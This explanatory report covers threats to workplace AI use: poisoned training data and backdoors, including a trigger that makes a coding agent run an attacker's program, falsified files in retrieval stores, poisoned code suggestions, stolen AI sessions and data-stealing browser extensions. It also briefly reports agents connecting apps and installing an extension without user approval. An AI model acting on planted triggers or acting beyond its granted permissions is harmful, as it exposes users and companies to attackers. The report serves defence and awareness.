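For common questions, the tools draw on more varied sources than this example suggests. Chen and colleagues asked 1,000 questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable, and compared the websites each AI tool cited with those in Google's top ten results. The overlap was only 4% for GPT-4o and 15% for Perplexity. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results shared about 18% of their sources. The overlap can be greater on some subjects, such as medicine, where *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44% of the top five ordinary results.

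Checking a second tool therefore helps more on a well-covered question, where it has probably read different pages, than on an obscure one, where a planted page is most likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues found that AI tools' sources overlapped slightly more for specialised products than for famous brands. The specialised products still had many independent reviews, whereas a made-up contest has none.

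Disagreement between tools is more useful than agreement. Claude didn't name Germain, which would have been a good reason to look further even if Claude just hadn't searched. When two tools agree, the worker can compare their links to see whether they rely on the same page. The worker can also use an ordinary search, adding "-AI" to a Google query to remove the AI answer. Scam numbers appear in ordinary results too, but the worker can see which website each one came from before deciding whether to call.

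## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

A false web page can mislead an AI search tool only while the tool can still find it, but text planted in a model's training data affects the model even after the original page is deleted. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, measured how much planted text this takes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough for every size of model they trained, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

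The planted documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's context contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Otherwise the model behaves normally.

### How the experiment worked

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. Later stages turn it into an assistant that follows requests and refuses dangerous ones. Souly and colleagues used only pretraining for their main set of models.

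The researchers built models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, training each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger phrase, then a run of random words, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. They chose this effect because it is easy to measure and can be tested straight after pretraining. They trained every combination three times, and extra runs on the two smaller sizes brought the total to 72 models.

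The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring how unpredictable its text was. On their scale, a rise of 50 means the text has noticeably broken down. In models trained on 250 poisoned documents, the trigger caused a rise of more than 200, whatever the model's size. Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share 0.00016%, or roughly one token in 620,000. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach that share.

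| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no safer from poisoning. They would be safer if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, because few people could get 155,000 documents into a training set. The researchers suggest that the poison is more diluted in a larger model's training data, but that larger models also need fewer examples to learn.

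Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also tested fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a finished model further on selected examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

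The rule does not hold for every kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden bias in favour of a subject, such as Catholicism, write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, but other models trained on the rest still picked up the bias. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the count, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general damage to a model's quality also grows with the poisoned share. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple link between a trigger and a response.

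### Why ordinary use would not reveal a backdoor

Souly and colleagues compared one of their poisoned models with the original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. A worker could use such a model for years without noticing the poisoning, because nobody types the trigger by accident. Testing the model on everyday tasks before buying it would not reveal the poisoning.

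An attacker can supply the trigger later, for instance in a web page that the assistant reads. Anthropic gives the example of a site that makes assistants unusable whenever they fetch its pages. The resulting gibberish would be easy for the worker to notice, but it would look like a malfunction.

Other triggers could be much harder to spot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file locations containing a particular company's name as triggers. People at that company would set off the backdoor themselves by including such locations in ordinary requests, while testers elsewhere would see nothing wrong. The effect was also more serious than gibberish. The model was an agent that operated a computer by typing commands, and the trigger made it download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

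### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor would reach the users of a commercial assistant. They say they did not assess whether one would survive realistic later training, although some later papers, including the one by Hu and colleagues, cite the study as if it had shown this. Their one small test suggests that later training can weaken a backdoor. They had planted a switch to German, and when they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the switch almost disappeared in one model and became much rarer in another. The test favoured the defence because the extra training targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do so precisely. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the study's main result holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour.

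Follow-up studies in 2026 had different results on whether later clean training disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that it switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, and it survived three further stages of clean training. They counted a request as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. The file-location trigger succeeded for 92.7% of requests in their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, and 13.1% in the smallest. An odd string of characters that the attacker had to plant succeeded for only 10.5% in the largest model.

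To get those results, Hu and colleagues poisoned about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data. When they cut this to 2,500, still ten times the number in the 2025 study, and used the odd string, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. However, success rose with model size throughout their tests. They expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one that size.

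Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite effect of model size. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. Pretraining on this text shifted the models' preferences by about 20 percentage points. Ordinary instruction training then removed most of the shift, leaving less than 15% of it in the larger models. Training on everyday conversations may wear away a general preference like this more easily than the specific response planted in the other study, which none of those conversations sets off, though neither study tested this.

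Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely planted text is to reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from a public web archive and simulated adding comments. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. Together, these rates give each page about a 0.13% chance of adding a poisoned document to the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 such documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work but possible with automation. The filters came from one openly published system, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The same method showed that text in advertisements would almost never get through.

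### False files in a company's document store

Attackers can also target the company files that a workplace assistant such as Copilot searches before it answers, rather than the training data. A false file there affects answers without changing the model, so removing the file corrects later answers. Removing a backdoor, however, means training the model again.

A false document can change an answer only if it resembles the question closely enough for the search to pick it and then leads the model to the wrong conclusion. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), with five such texts planted for each question, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time, even though the document store held millions of texts. The size of the store offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. The paper also reports that the defences tested were not good enough.

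The search may also return the genuine document, and then the model has to choose between the two. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack for this situation. In the planted text, the attacker mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as out of date and presents the false one as the latest information. An early version worked only for the exact question it was written for. The researchers then used a language model to write false background material that could also affect related questions.

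Suppose Dana, who pays invoices, asks her AI assistant how large a payment she can make without a second signature. The limit in the staff handbook is £5,000, but somebody with access to the shared folder has added a file called "Updated payment rules". The assistant answers £20,000 and adds that the handbook's figure is old. Dana would see a confident answer with a link to a real company file, and the explanation would sound reasonable because companies do change their rules.

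### Whether users catch poisoned suggestions

The best evidence on what people notice comes from programmers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, first surveyed 238 people, most of them computer science students. About 95% had used AI coding tools. In a follow-up by email, 91.9% of those who replied did not know what poisoning attacks were.

Oh and colleagues then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity, and gave them three short programming tasks. Ten developers had no AI tool, ten had a tool that completes code as the user types, and ten had one that writes code from a description. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code when a request contained certain words, which came up naturally in the tasks. Nobody told the developers about the poisoning.

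The table shows the percentage of each group whose finished code had each weakness. The first two rows cover the first task, storing social security numbers securely.

| Weakness in the finished code | No AI tool | Tool that completes code | Tool that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| A weak encryption method | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Open to database attacks | 90% | 80% | 90% |
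| Open to attacks through system commands | 20% | 50% | 70% |

In the group whose tool wrote code from a description, 33 of the 34 weaknesses came directly from the planted suggestions, compared with 13 of 24 in the group whose tool completed code. Many developers in the second group began by copying examples from the web, so the tool had fewer chances to mislead them. The database row calls for caution, because nine in ten developers made that mistake without an AI tool.

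Security specialists did no better overall. Most of them already knew about these kinds of weakness, but they concentrated on making the program work, and one said he was too rushed to think about security. Only three of the ten people whose tool wrote code rejected or corrected some of its insecure suggestions, and one of those three did so because he doubted the code would run, not because he thought it was unsafe. Survey respondents had said they trusted code-writing tools less than the other kind, but the developers in the laboratory accepted far more of the planted code from them.

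The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only ten people, the tasks were not their real work, and time was short. The 2023 tools were also much weaker than current ones. Even so, office workers would probably not do better, since the participants were professionals checking work in their own field. They tested whether the code ran, which does not reveal poisoning because poisoned code also runs. An insecure suggestion is also poor evidence of an attack. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, a popular coding tool, had security weaknesses without any deliberate poisoning.

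Research since then has focused on what poisoned models do, and less is known about whether users notice. Hu and colleagues measured their agents' commands without anyone reviewing them. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a November paper on backdoors in coding agents, describes experiments in closed test environments without real users and calls the risk "currently underexplored". Users may also have less chance to catch a poisoned agent, because it can run a command without showing it to anyone first, whereas the developers in 2023 could see the insecure code before they accepted it.

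### What a worker can notice and what only a developer can test

A worker has the best chance of noticing poisoned data when it is in a document store, because someone can open the file containing the false text. One sign is an answer that conflicts with a document the worker already knows. Another is a source file that somebody created or changed recently, especially if that person has no obvious reason to edit it. Both signs also appear when a company really changes a rule. Most shared folders show who last edited a file and when, and Dana can ask the finance manager whether the limit has changed. A newer date is not reliable evidence, since an attacker can label a planted file as the latest version. Agreement among several files is not much better, because an attacker may have planted them all.

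A worker has no way to spot a backdoor in a model until something triggers it. If an assistant suddenly writes nonsense or switches language, an ordinary fault is much more likely than a backdoor. Saving the exact request and any page or file the assistant was reading is still worthwhile, because they would contain the trigger if there was one. A planted preference would be even harder to notice, because the answers would always look normal.

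Developers can search the training data, question the finished model and examine its internal activity, but these checks also miss some attacks. Draganov and colleagues gave a filter a full description of their attack, and it still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Direct questions worked better. When the bias needed no trigger, a second model judging the answers found something suspicious in 100% of the tests, but also in 30% of the tests on a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the bias depended on a trigger. For document stores, *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoned answers from patterns in the model's internal activity, which an ordinary user of a commercial assistant can't see.

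Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because an attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about finding the poison and recommend checking what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a particular command, which software can block or ask a person to confirm. A check by the user has the weaknesses of any approval prompt, and most of the developers in the 2023 study missed insecure code in a program they had been asked to write themselves.

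## Stolen sign-ins to AI accounts

Someone who steals the sign-in to an AI account doesn't need to poison the model or plant text for it to read, and the assistant works normally for both the thief and the owner. On 2 August 2026 a criminal vendor released a batch of stolen data on the messaging service Telegram. Infostealer malware had collected the data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, searched the data for access to AI accounts.

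### What Okta found in the stolen data

The batch contained a folder for each infected computer, with passwords, session tokens and API keys (access codes that let a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense). Okta's researchers searched for the patterns that mark each company's tokens, then counted those that had not expired by the day of the release.

| Company | Different session tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
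|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Gamma (presentations) | 160 | 131 | 154 |
| Notion (notes) | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| Cursor (programming) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from the table because it encrypts its sign-in tokens, and Okta counted encrypted tokens separately. Okta found 2,937 of these, most of them from OpenAI, and another 555 tokens in a related readable format that probably gave access to AI services. It reports that 1,843 tokens in these two formats had not expired.

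Okta's conclusion that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google sign-in counts as AI-related. Google uses one token for all its services, including Gmail and Gemini. Anthropic's tokens, which are specific to its AI services, were on about 7% of the computers.

A thief probably could not have used every unexpired token, because a token can stop working before its expiry date, for example if the owner signs out or the company cancels it. The search also found 24 API keys that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two smaller services.

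The vendor gave this batch away to attract buyers for weekly or monthly subscriptions to newer data. In December 2025 the security company eSentire found similar data on sale for $10 per infected computer. Each bundle included a ChatGPT or OpenAI sign-in and whatever else the malware had copied, such as bank passwords. One criminal had posted the sign-ins for 25 OpenAI accounts for free.

Cheap AI access does not always come from a stolen sign-in. eSentire also saw shared ChatGPT Plus accounts for $6.99 a month, which it thinks sellers had either bought with stolen credit cards or taken from infostealer data. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes discounts of 70% to 90%, but its *Free tokens for sale* traces many of these to sellers who open fake accounts and collect the free credit that AI companies offer new customers. One seller asked $40 for such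 an account and claimed it was better than a hacked one because the provider was less likely to shut it down. He had a history of cheating customers, but the claim is plausible because the real owner of a hacked account can complain.

### How a thief gets in without the password or the code

An infection usually begins with a download. One infected computer belonged to someone in Israel who had installed a tampered copy of the video game *Hearts of Iron IV*.

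When a person signs in to an AI assistant, the website checks the password and, if the account requires it, a second proof such as a code from a phone. It then gives the browser a session token, which the browser sends with every later request. The website accepts the token as evidence that the person has already passed these checks.

The malware then reads the files and memory where the browser keeps its tokens, or waits for the user to sign in somewhere new, and sends what it finds to the criminal's server (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). Ackerman and colleagues, who work on Google's Chrome browser, say that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system.

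The criminal then sells the data or uses it. Anyone who has the token can send it to the website from another computer, and the website will act as if the owner had already signed in there. The thief skips the sign-in page, so they don't need the password or the code. Stronger sign-in methods such as passkeys, which replace the password with a key stored on the user's device, don't help either, because they protect the same page.

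A stolen token can last for weeks. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, a Claude session lasts 28 days and renews whenever the person uses the website. Someone who uses Claude every day may therefore go months without signing in again, and a thief could presumably keep renewing a copied session in the same way.

Companies can make a stolen token less useful. Some accept connections only from their own network, and some watch for a session that appears on a different device. Okta, which sells a product that detects this, says criminals use special browsers and relay services to make their connection resemble the victim's.

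A newer defence ties the session to one computer. Ackerman and colleagues describe how Chrome creates a secret key inside the computer's security chip, where malware can't copy it. The website issues tokens that expire quickly and renews them only if the browser proves it has the key, so a stolen token soon becomes useless. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that this was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Okta's count does not separate tokens with this protection, so the Google row in the table may overstate the danger. Other websites have to add support themselves, and Okta says this is still at an early stage.

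### What a thief gains from an AI account

ChatGPT keeps conversations by default, so an account can contain years of work. Alexander Feick of eSentire says that a heavy user's account may expose sensitive company information in prompts, files and links to other services. A criminal could use this for extortion or to write convincing scam emails. Fake browser extensions can also copy conversations without giving the thief access to the account.

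Connectors can give an intruder access to other services. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT account can be central to a set of connected tools. If a mailbox is connected, an intruder can ask the assistant to search it. In Hurley's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, Ryan Anschutz of IBM compared this with criminals taking over a work mailbox and quietly reading the email. IBM (2026) adds that an intruder could alter an assistant's output or add malicious prompts, but gives no example of this happening.

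The best-documented gain for thieves is free use of a paid service. In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed some Claude users to say that a criminal was using stolen sessions to consume their usage allowance. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* quotes much of the email. Anthropic had signed the affected users out and removed their saved payment cards. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*, it also refunded charges it identified as unauthorised.

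One recipient wrote on Reddit that he had downloaded a pirated game and that two-factor authentication had not protected him. Anthropic said the malware was a general kind unrelated to Claude. The criminal had apparently started picking Claude sessions out of data that infostealers had already collected, so the theft may have happened long before the misuse.

The cost to a victim depends on the account's settings. If a subscriber has set Claude to top up extra usage credits automatically, a thief can trigger further purchases, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves using saved payment details to buy gift subscriptions.

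Stolen API keys can cost far more because many have no spending limit. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, handled cases in which criminals began using an exposed key within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Some services use stolen keys to resell AI access. An office worker who only uses a chat window probably has no API key, but someone who has connected an AI service to a spreadsheet or script may have one.

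Criminals seem to have become more interested in AI accounts during 2026. After IBM published its report in February, Anschutz told Hurley there was no indication that infostealers were singling out AI desktop programs. By August, someone was deliberately selecting Claude sessions. Okta also reports that newer infostealers search specifically for AI companies' keys.

### Why accounts for sale do not prove misuse or a breach

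IBM's February report said that infostealers had exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. Group-IB, a security company in Singapore, had earlier found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT data over about a year, peaking in May 2023, according to TechTarget's *ChatGPT users at risk for credential theft* (2023). Its later count found more than 225,000 sets of infostealer data with ChatGPT credentials between January and October 2023, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Credentials* (2024).

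These numbers don't form a trend, since one counts devices, another counts sets of stolen data and the third counts credentials. Anschutz told Hurley that IBM's figure was in line with the year before. IBM also looked for Copilot and Gemini credentials but could not identify them, because people sign in to those assistants with a general Microsoft or Google account.

IBM's press release presents the 300,000 credentials as a sign that AI platforms now carry the same risk as other business software. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) adds that none of them was still valid. They matched infections and leaks from 2024 and earlier, so sellers in 2025 were offering old data. An infostealer copies everything it can find, and a buyer who wants the bank password may never open the ChatGPT account. But the age of stolen data is little reassurance to a worker, since the Claude sessions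 may also have been collected some time before anyone used them.

Large collections of stolen credentials can also be mistaken for a breach of the AI company. In February 2025 a seller on a criminal forum claimed to have sign-ins for 20 million OpenAI accounts. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the security company Kela independently compared the seller's sample with its own archive of infostealer data and found every credential there. The sample came from more than a dozen sources, which would be strange if one intruder had copied it from OpenAI. Kela could check only the sample, so the figure of 20 million is unconfirmed.

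OpenAI had responded similarly to Group-IB's count in 2023, attributing it to "commodity malware on people's devices and not an OpenAI breach". After a breach of the company, every user may need to act, but an infostealer infection affects only particular computers, and a new password typed on an infected computer may be stolen too.

### Testing the signs of a stolen session

The main assistants let users see where someone has signed in to their account. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* and Microsoft's *What is the Recent activity page?*

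| Account | What the user can see | What the list leaves out | Time needed to sign out everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Device or browser, approximate place, time of sign-in | Connected apps and sessions in OpenAI's command-line coding tool | Up to 30 minutes |
| Claude | Device and browser, approximate place, last use | Sign-ins to Claude Code, which have their own list | Immediate |
| Microsoft account, for the consumer Copilot | When, where and how someone used the account | Anything older than 30 days | Up to 24 hours |

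An **unknown device or place** in the list is worth investigating, and a thief who signed in with a stolen password should appear there. A stolen token is harder to detect because it belongs to a session the owner already has, so the thief may not get a separate entry. The OpenAI and Anthropic help pages don't explain how a copied session would appear. Claude's list shows when each session was last used, which could reveal unexpected activity, such as at three in the morning. ChatGPT's list shows the sign-in time, which would not change when a thief used a stolen token.

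False alarms are common too. The companies estimate a sign-in's location from the internet connection, so a virtual private network (VPN) or a mobile phone can make the owner appear to be in another city. Many workers have no list of sign-ins, because ChatGPT does not offer one for accounts linked to a company's single sign-on system.

**Conversations or connectors that the user did not create** are stronger evidence, because they show what somebody did with the account, not just where they connected from. The main innocent explanation is that the account is shared. An agent may also have connected an app by itself, as the agents in Hossen's experiment did. Finding nothing unfamiliar is only weak evidence that the account is safe, because a thief can read old conversations without starting new ones, or delete any they start. Connectors need a separate check, since the session lists don't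 include them.

Anthropic told affected users to think back to whether their usage limits had "refilled and then drained" while they were not using Claude. The timing matters because a long document or an agent working in the background can also use up an allowance quickly. Gridinsoft, a security company, suggests ruling out the user's own programs before blaming a fast drop on malware. The sign is much stronger if the allowance keeps falling after the user has stopped every task and closed every program connected to the account.

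eSentire says a company may take months to notice extra usage on its account, because the thief's requests are mixed with those of many employees. Unit 42 says a company may not learn about a stolen API key until the bill arrives. An individual worker could not be expected to notice the extra usage or see the bill.

People probably trust **sign-in alerts** more than any other sign of an attack, but a thief who replays a token does not sign in and so may not trigger one. Microsoft's *What happens if there's an unusual sign-in to your account* describes emails and text messages about attempts from a new place or device, which the account's owner can also trigger by travelling or installing a new app. ChatGPT sends login emails to people who have turned on an optional setting called Advanced Account Security. According to OpenAI's page of the same name, the setting is available for eligible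 personal accounts but not for accounts that a company manages.

ChatGPT also shows a warning in response to sudden jumps in activity or several sessions at once, which could in principle catch a stolen token. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* says that these warnings are often precautionary and suggests that users who keep getting them turn off any VPN. Sharing an account can also trigger them. Attackers can also fake an alert, as Permiso's researchers showed by getting ChatGPT to display a false new-device notice, so it is safer to check the account's own settings.

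In the Claude case, some users probably noticed first that Anthropic had signed them out and removed their card. Being signed out is normally harmless, but if the card is also missing, that is a good reason to look for an official message. An unexpected receipt for a gift subscription or extra credits is also unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

### Whether signing out cancels a stolen token

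Signing out everywhere cancels stolen copies of a session. Anthropic told its users that ending a session stops it on every device, including the thief's. The delay at other companies may come from how some tokens work. Okta explains that certain tokens carry their own signed proof of what the holder may do, so a server can accept them without checking a central list. Such a token can keep working briefly after the company ends the session.

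OpenAI warns that turning on two-factor authentication doesn't end existing logins. It advises people to reset their password first, which it says ends all ChatGPT sessions within 30 minutes. People who sign in through Google or Microsoft have to change the password for that account instead, and should end their sessions there too, since a thief with the Google session may be able to sign straight back in to ChatGPT. API keys and Claude Code's tokens keep working after the user signs out of all sessions, so the user must delete them separately.

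None of this removes the malware, which can copy the next token as soon as the user signs in again. Malwarebytes therefore recommends cleaning the computer first, then securing the email account, changing the passwords saved in the browser, and finally adding the payment card again. A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the computer is clean. The Reddit user said that Windows' built-in protection had missed his infection. After he had Claude remove it, an experienced malware tester still told him to wipe the computer.

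A worker on an office computer should report the infection before trying to repair anything, because the infostealer has probably taken sign-ins to other company systems. Meanwhile, the worker can sign out everywhere from a different device, such as a phone. Anthropic found no sign that phones or tablets were involved in the Claude thefts. Claude's mobile apps have no button for signing out everywhere, so the worker would have to open the website in the phone's browser.

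## Fake AI browser extensions that copied conversations

A thief can also copy a worker's AI conversations without stealing the sign-in, by getting the worker to install a malicious browser extension. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as an ad blocker or a spelling checker. At the end of December 2025, the security company OX Security reported two extensions in Google's Chrome Web Store that copied conversations with ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Together, the extensions had about 900,000 users.

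The larger extension, with over 600,000 users, was "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI". The other was "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more". OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes both as altered copies of a genuine product from the company AITOPIA that adds a sidebar to any website for chatting with several AI models. The copies provided the same sidebar, so people got the tool they wanted and had no reason to complain.

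The extensions copied conversations from the official ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites. If someone tried an extension's sidebar once and went back to ChatGPT's own page, the extension would still have copied everything they typed there.

### How an extension can read what is on a page

Encryption protects a conversation as it travels between the AI company and the browser, but the browser has to decrypt it to show it on the screen. An extension with permission to read all websites can read the decrypted conversation, so the padlock in the address bar does not protect against it.

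The fake sidebars checked whether the current page's address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek". If it did, they copied the questions and answers from the page and saved them on the user's computer. Every 30 minutes they sent the saved text to the operator's server, along with the addresses of all open tabs. Addresses can reveal what someone has searched for, the names of a company's internal systems, and sometimes a session token.

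The extensions first asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", as many legitimate programs do. In fact, they gave each user a permanent ID and linked it to complete conversations, which often contain names. The operator of Chat GPT for Chrome claimed in its privacy policy to collect no personal information and to keep all data on the user's computer, so users could not have learned from the policy that the extension copied their conversations.

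Refusing consent did not reliably stop the collection either. Microsoft investigated the same extensions in March 2026 and found that later updates switched it back on. Microsoft describes the stolen text as excerpts of chats, whereas OX Security describes whole conversations. It is safer for affected workers to assume that whole conversations were taken.

Microsoft's monitoring found the extensions active in more than 20,000 organisations, which is the best evidence that they reached workplaces. Microsoft does not report how many employees this involved or what they lost. In some cases, a browser with a built-in agent downloaded one of the extensions without asking for the user's explicit approval.

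### What badges, ratings and install counts are worth

Google had given Chat GPT for Chrome its "Featured" badge. According to Google's *Tips for using the Chrome Web Store*, staff review every extension before it gets the badge, and publishers can't pay for it. The reviewers check for good technical practice, ease of use and up-to-date programming methods. Google doesn't list every check, but the ones it names would not show what an extension does with the data it reads.

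The badge may also have helped the attackers find victims. Google told developers in *New extension badges coming to Chrome Web Store* that extensions with a badge may rank higher in the store's search results. OX Security reported both extensions on 29 December, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing them. When OX Security published its findings, both were still available and one still had its badge. They are no longer in the store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

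Extensions may also behave differently for reviewers than for victims. Zargarov's *Crypto Scam Extensions Masquerade as High-Profile Investors* describes about 30 extensions that behaved harmlessly for casual users and reviewers but sent selected users to pages that stole financial information. The campaign had only a few hundred installs.

User ratings mostly show whether an extension's advertised feature works. Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that hides the user's location, had 4.7 stars from 45,000 ratings in April 2025. By December it had been copying people's AI conversations for five months, and it still had 4.7 stars, from 58,000 ratings. Its score was the same in April 2026, from 63,000 ratings, after wide press coverage of the copying.

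Some ratings may also be fake. TechRadar's *Hundreds of shady Chrome VPN extensions target Russians* examined 369 suspicious extensions and found that 47% had more reviews than users. This may suggest manipulation, although an extension can also lose users while keeping their reviews. Google removed 362 of the extensions within about a month, but TechRadar found similar ones still in the store.

The fake sidebars had hundreds of thousands of users, so popularity alone doesn't show that an extension is safe. Researchers are more likely to eventually examine a popular extension, but many people may have lost data by then.

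### Urban VPN changed after people had installed it

Researchers at Koi Security, which sells protection against harmful extensions, found the copying in Urban VPN by scanning for extensions that could read AI chats. Urban VPN had more than 6 million Chrome users and a Featured badge, though the researchers had expected to find little-known products.

Older versions of Urban VPN did not collect AI conversations. On 9 July 2025 the publisher released version 5.5.0, which collected them from eight assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically. Chrome normally asks users for approval again only when an update needs wider permissions, and this one apparently did not. A worker who had checked the extension carefully in 2024 would have found nothing wrong and would not have noticed the later change.

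Unlike the fake sidebars, the update placed a script in the AI assistant's page that intercepted the data passing between the page and the AI company, so it had each answer before the browser displayed it. It kept collecting conversations when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, including an ad blocker. Together, the eight extensions had more than 8 million users.

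Unlike the sidebars' operator, Urban VPN's publisher is a registered company and disclosed some of its data collection, but users learned different things depending on where they looked.

| Where users could look | What the company told them |
|---|---|
| Consent screen during setup | It processed "ChatAI communication" to provide protection |
| Chrome Web Store page | It handled web history and website content, and did not sell data outside approved uses |
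| Privacy policy | It collected AI prompts and answers, and disclosed prompts for marketing analytics |

People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen. In its privacy policy, the company says that it collects prompts and answers, which supports Koi's central finding. The company shares browsing data with an affiliate, BiScience, which Koi describes as a data broker (a business that collects and sells personal data). Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this a grey area, because the company technically disclosed something that most people would never knowingly accept.

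By 18 December 2025 the publisher's extensions had disappeared from the Chrome store, though Malwarebytes still found them in Microsoft's store for Edge. Urban VPN later returned to the Chrome Web Store, where the *Urban VPN Proxy* page shows a version updated in February 2026 and doesn't mention the removal. The new description refers to visited addresses and advertisements but not AI chats, which doesn't establish whether the extension has stopped collecting those chats. *VPN Tool 'Featured' By Google Sold AI Chats, User Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that a user filed a proposed class action in California in December 2026, alleging that the company and its parent had wiretapped private conversations.

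Criminals use updates in the same way, sometimes by buying an extension that people already trust. In September 2026 the security company Socket reported a group of extensions that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. New owners had acquired five of them from their original developers and added the harmful code in automatic updates, according to CNews' *Хакеры крадут криптовалюту через расширения браузера Chrome. Россияне тоже в опасности* (2026). One had more than 70,000 Chrome users. A group called ShadyPanda spent seven years publishing legitimate extensions before it turned them malicious, according to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations*.

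Zargarov's *When Productivity Extensions Become Attack Platforms* describes 32 extensions that fetched their instructions from the operator's server, so the operator could change their behaviour without submitting a new version for store review.

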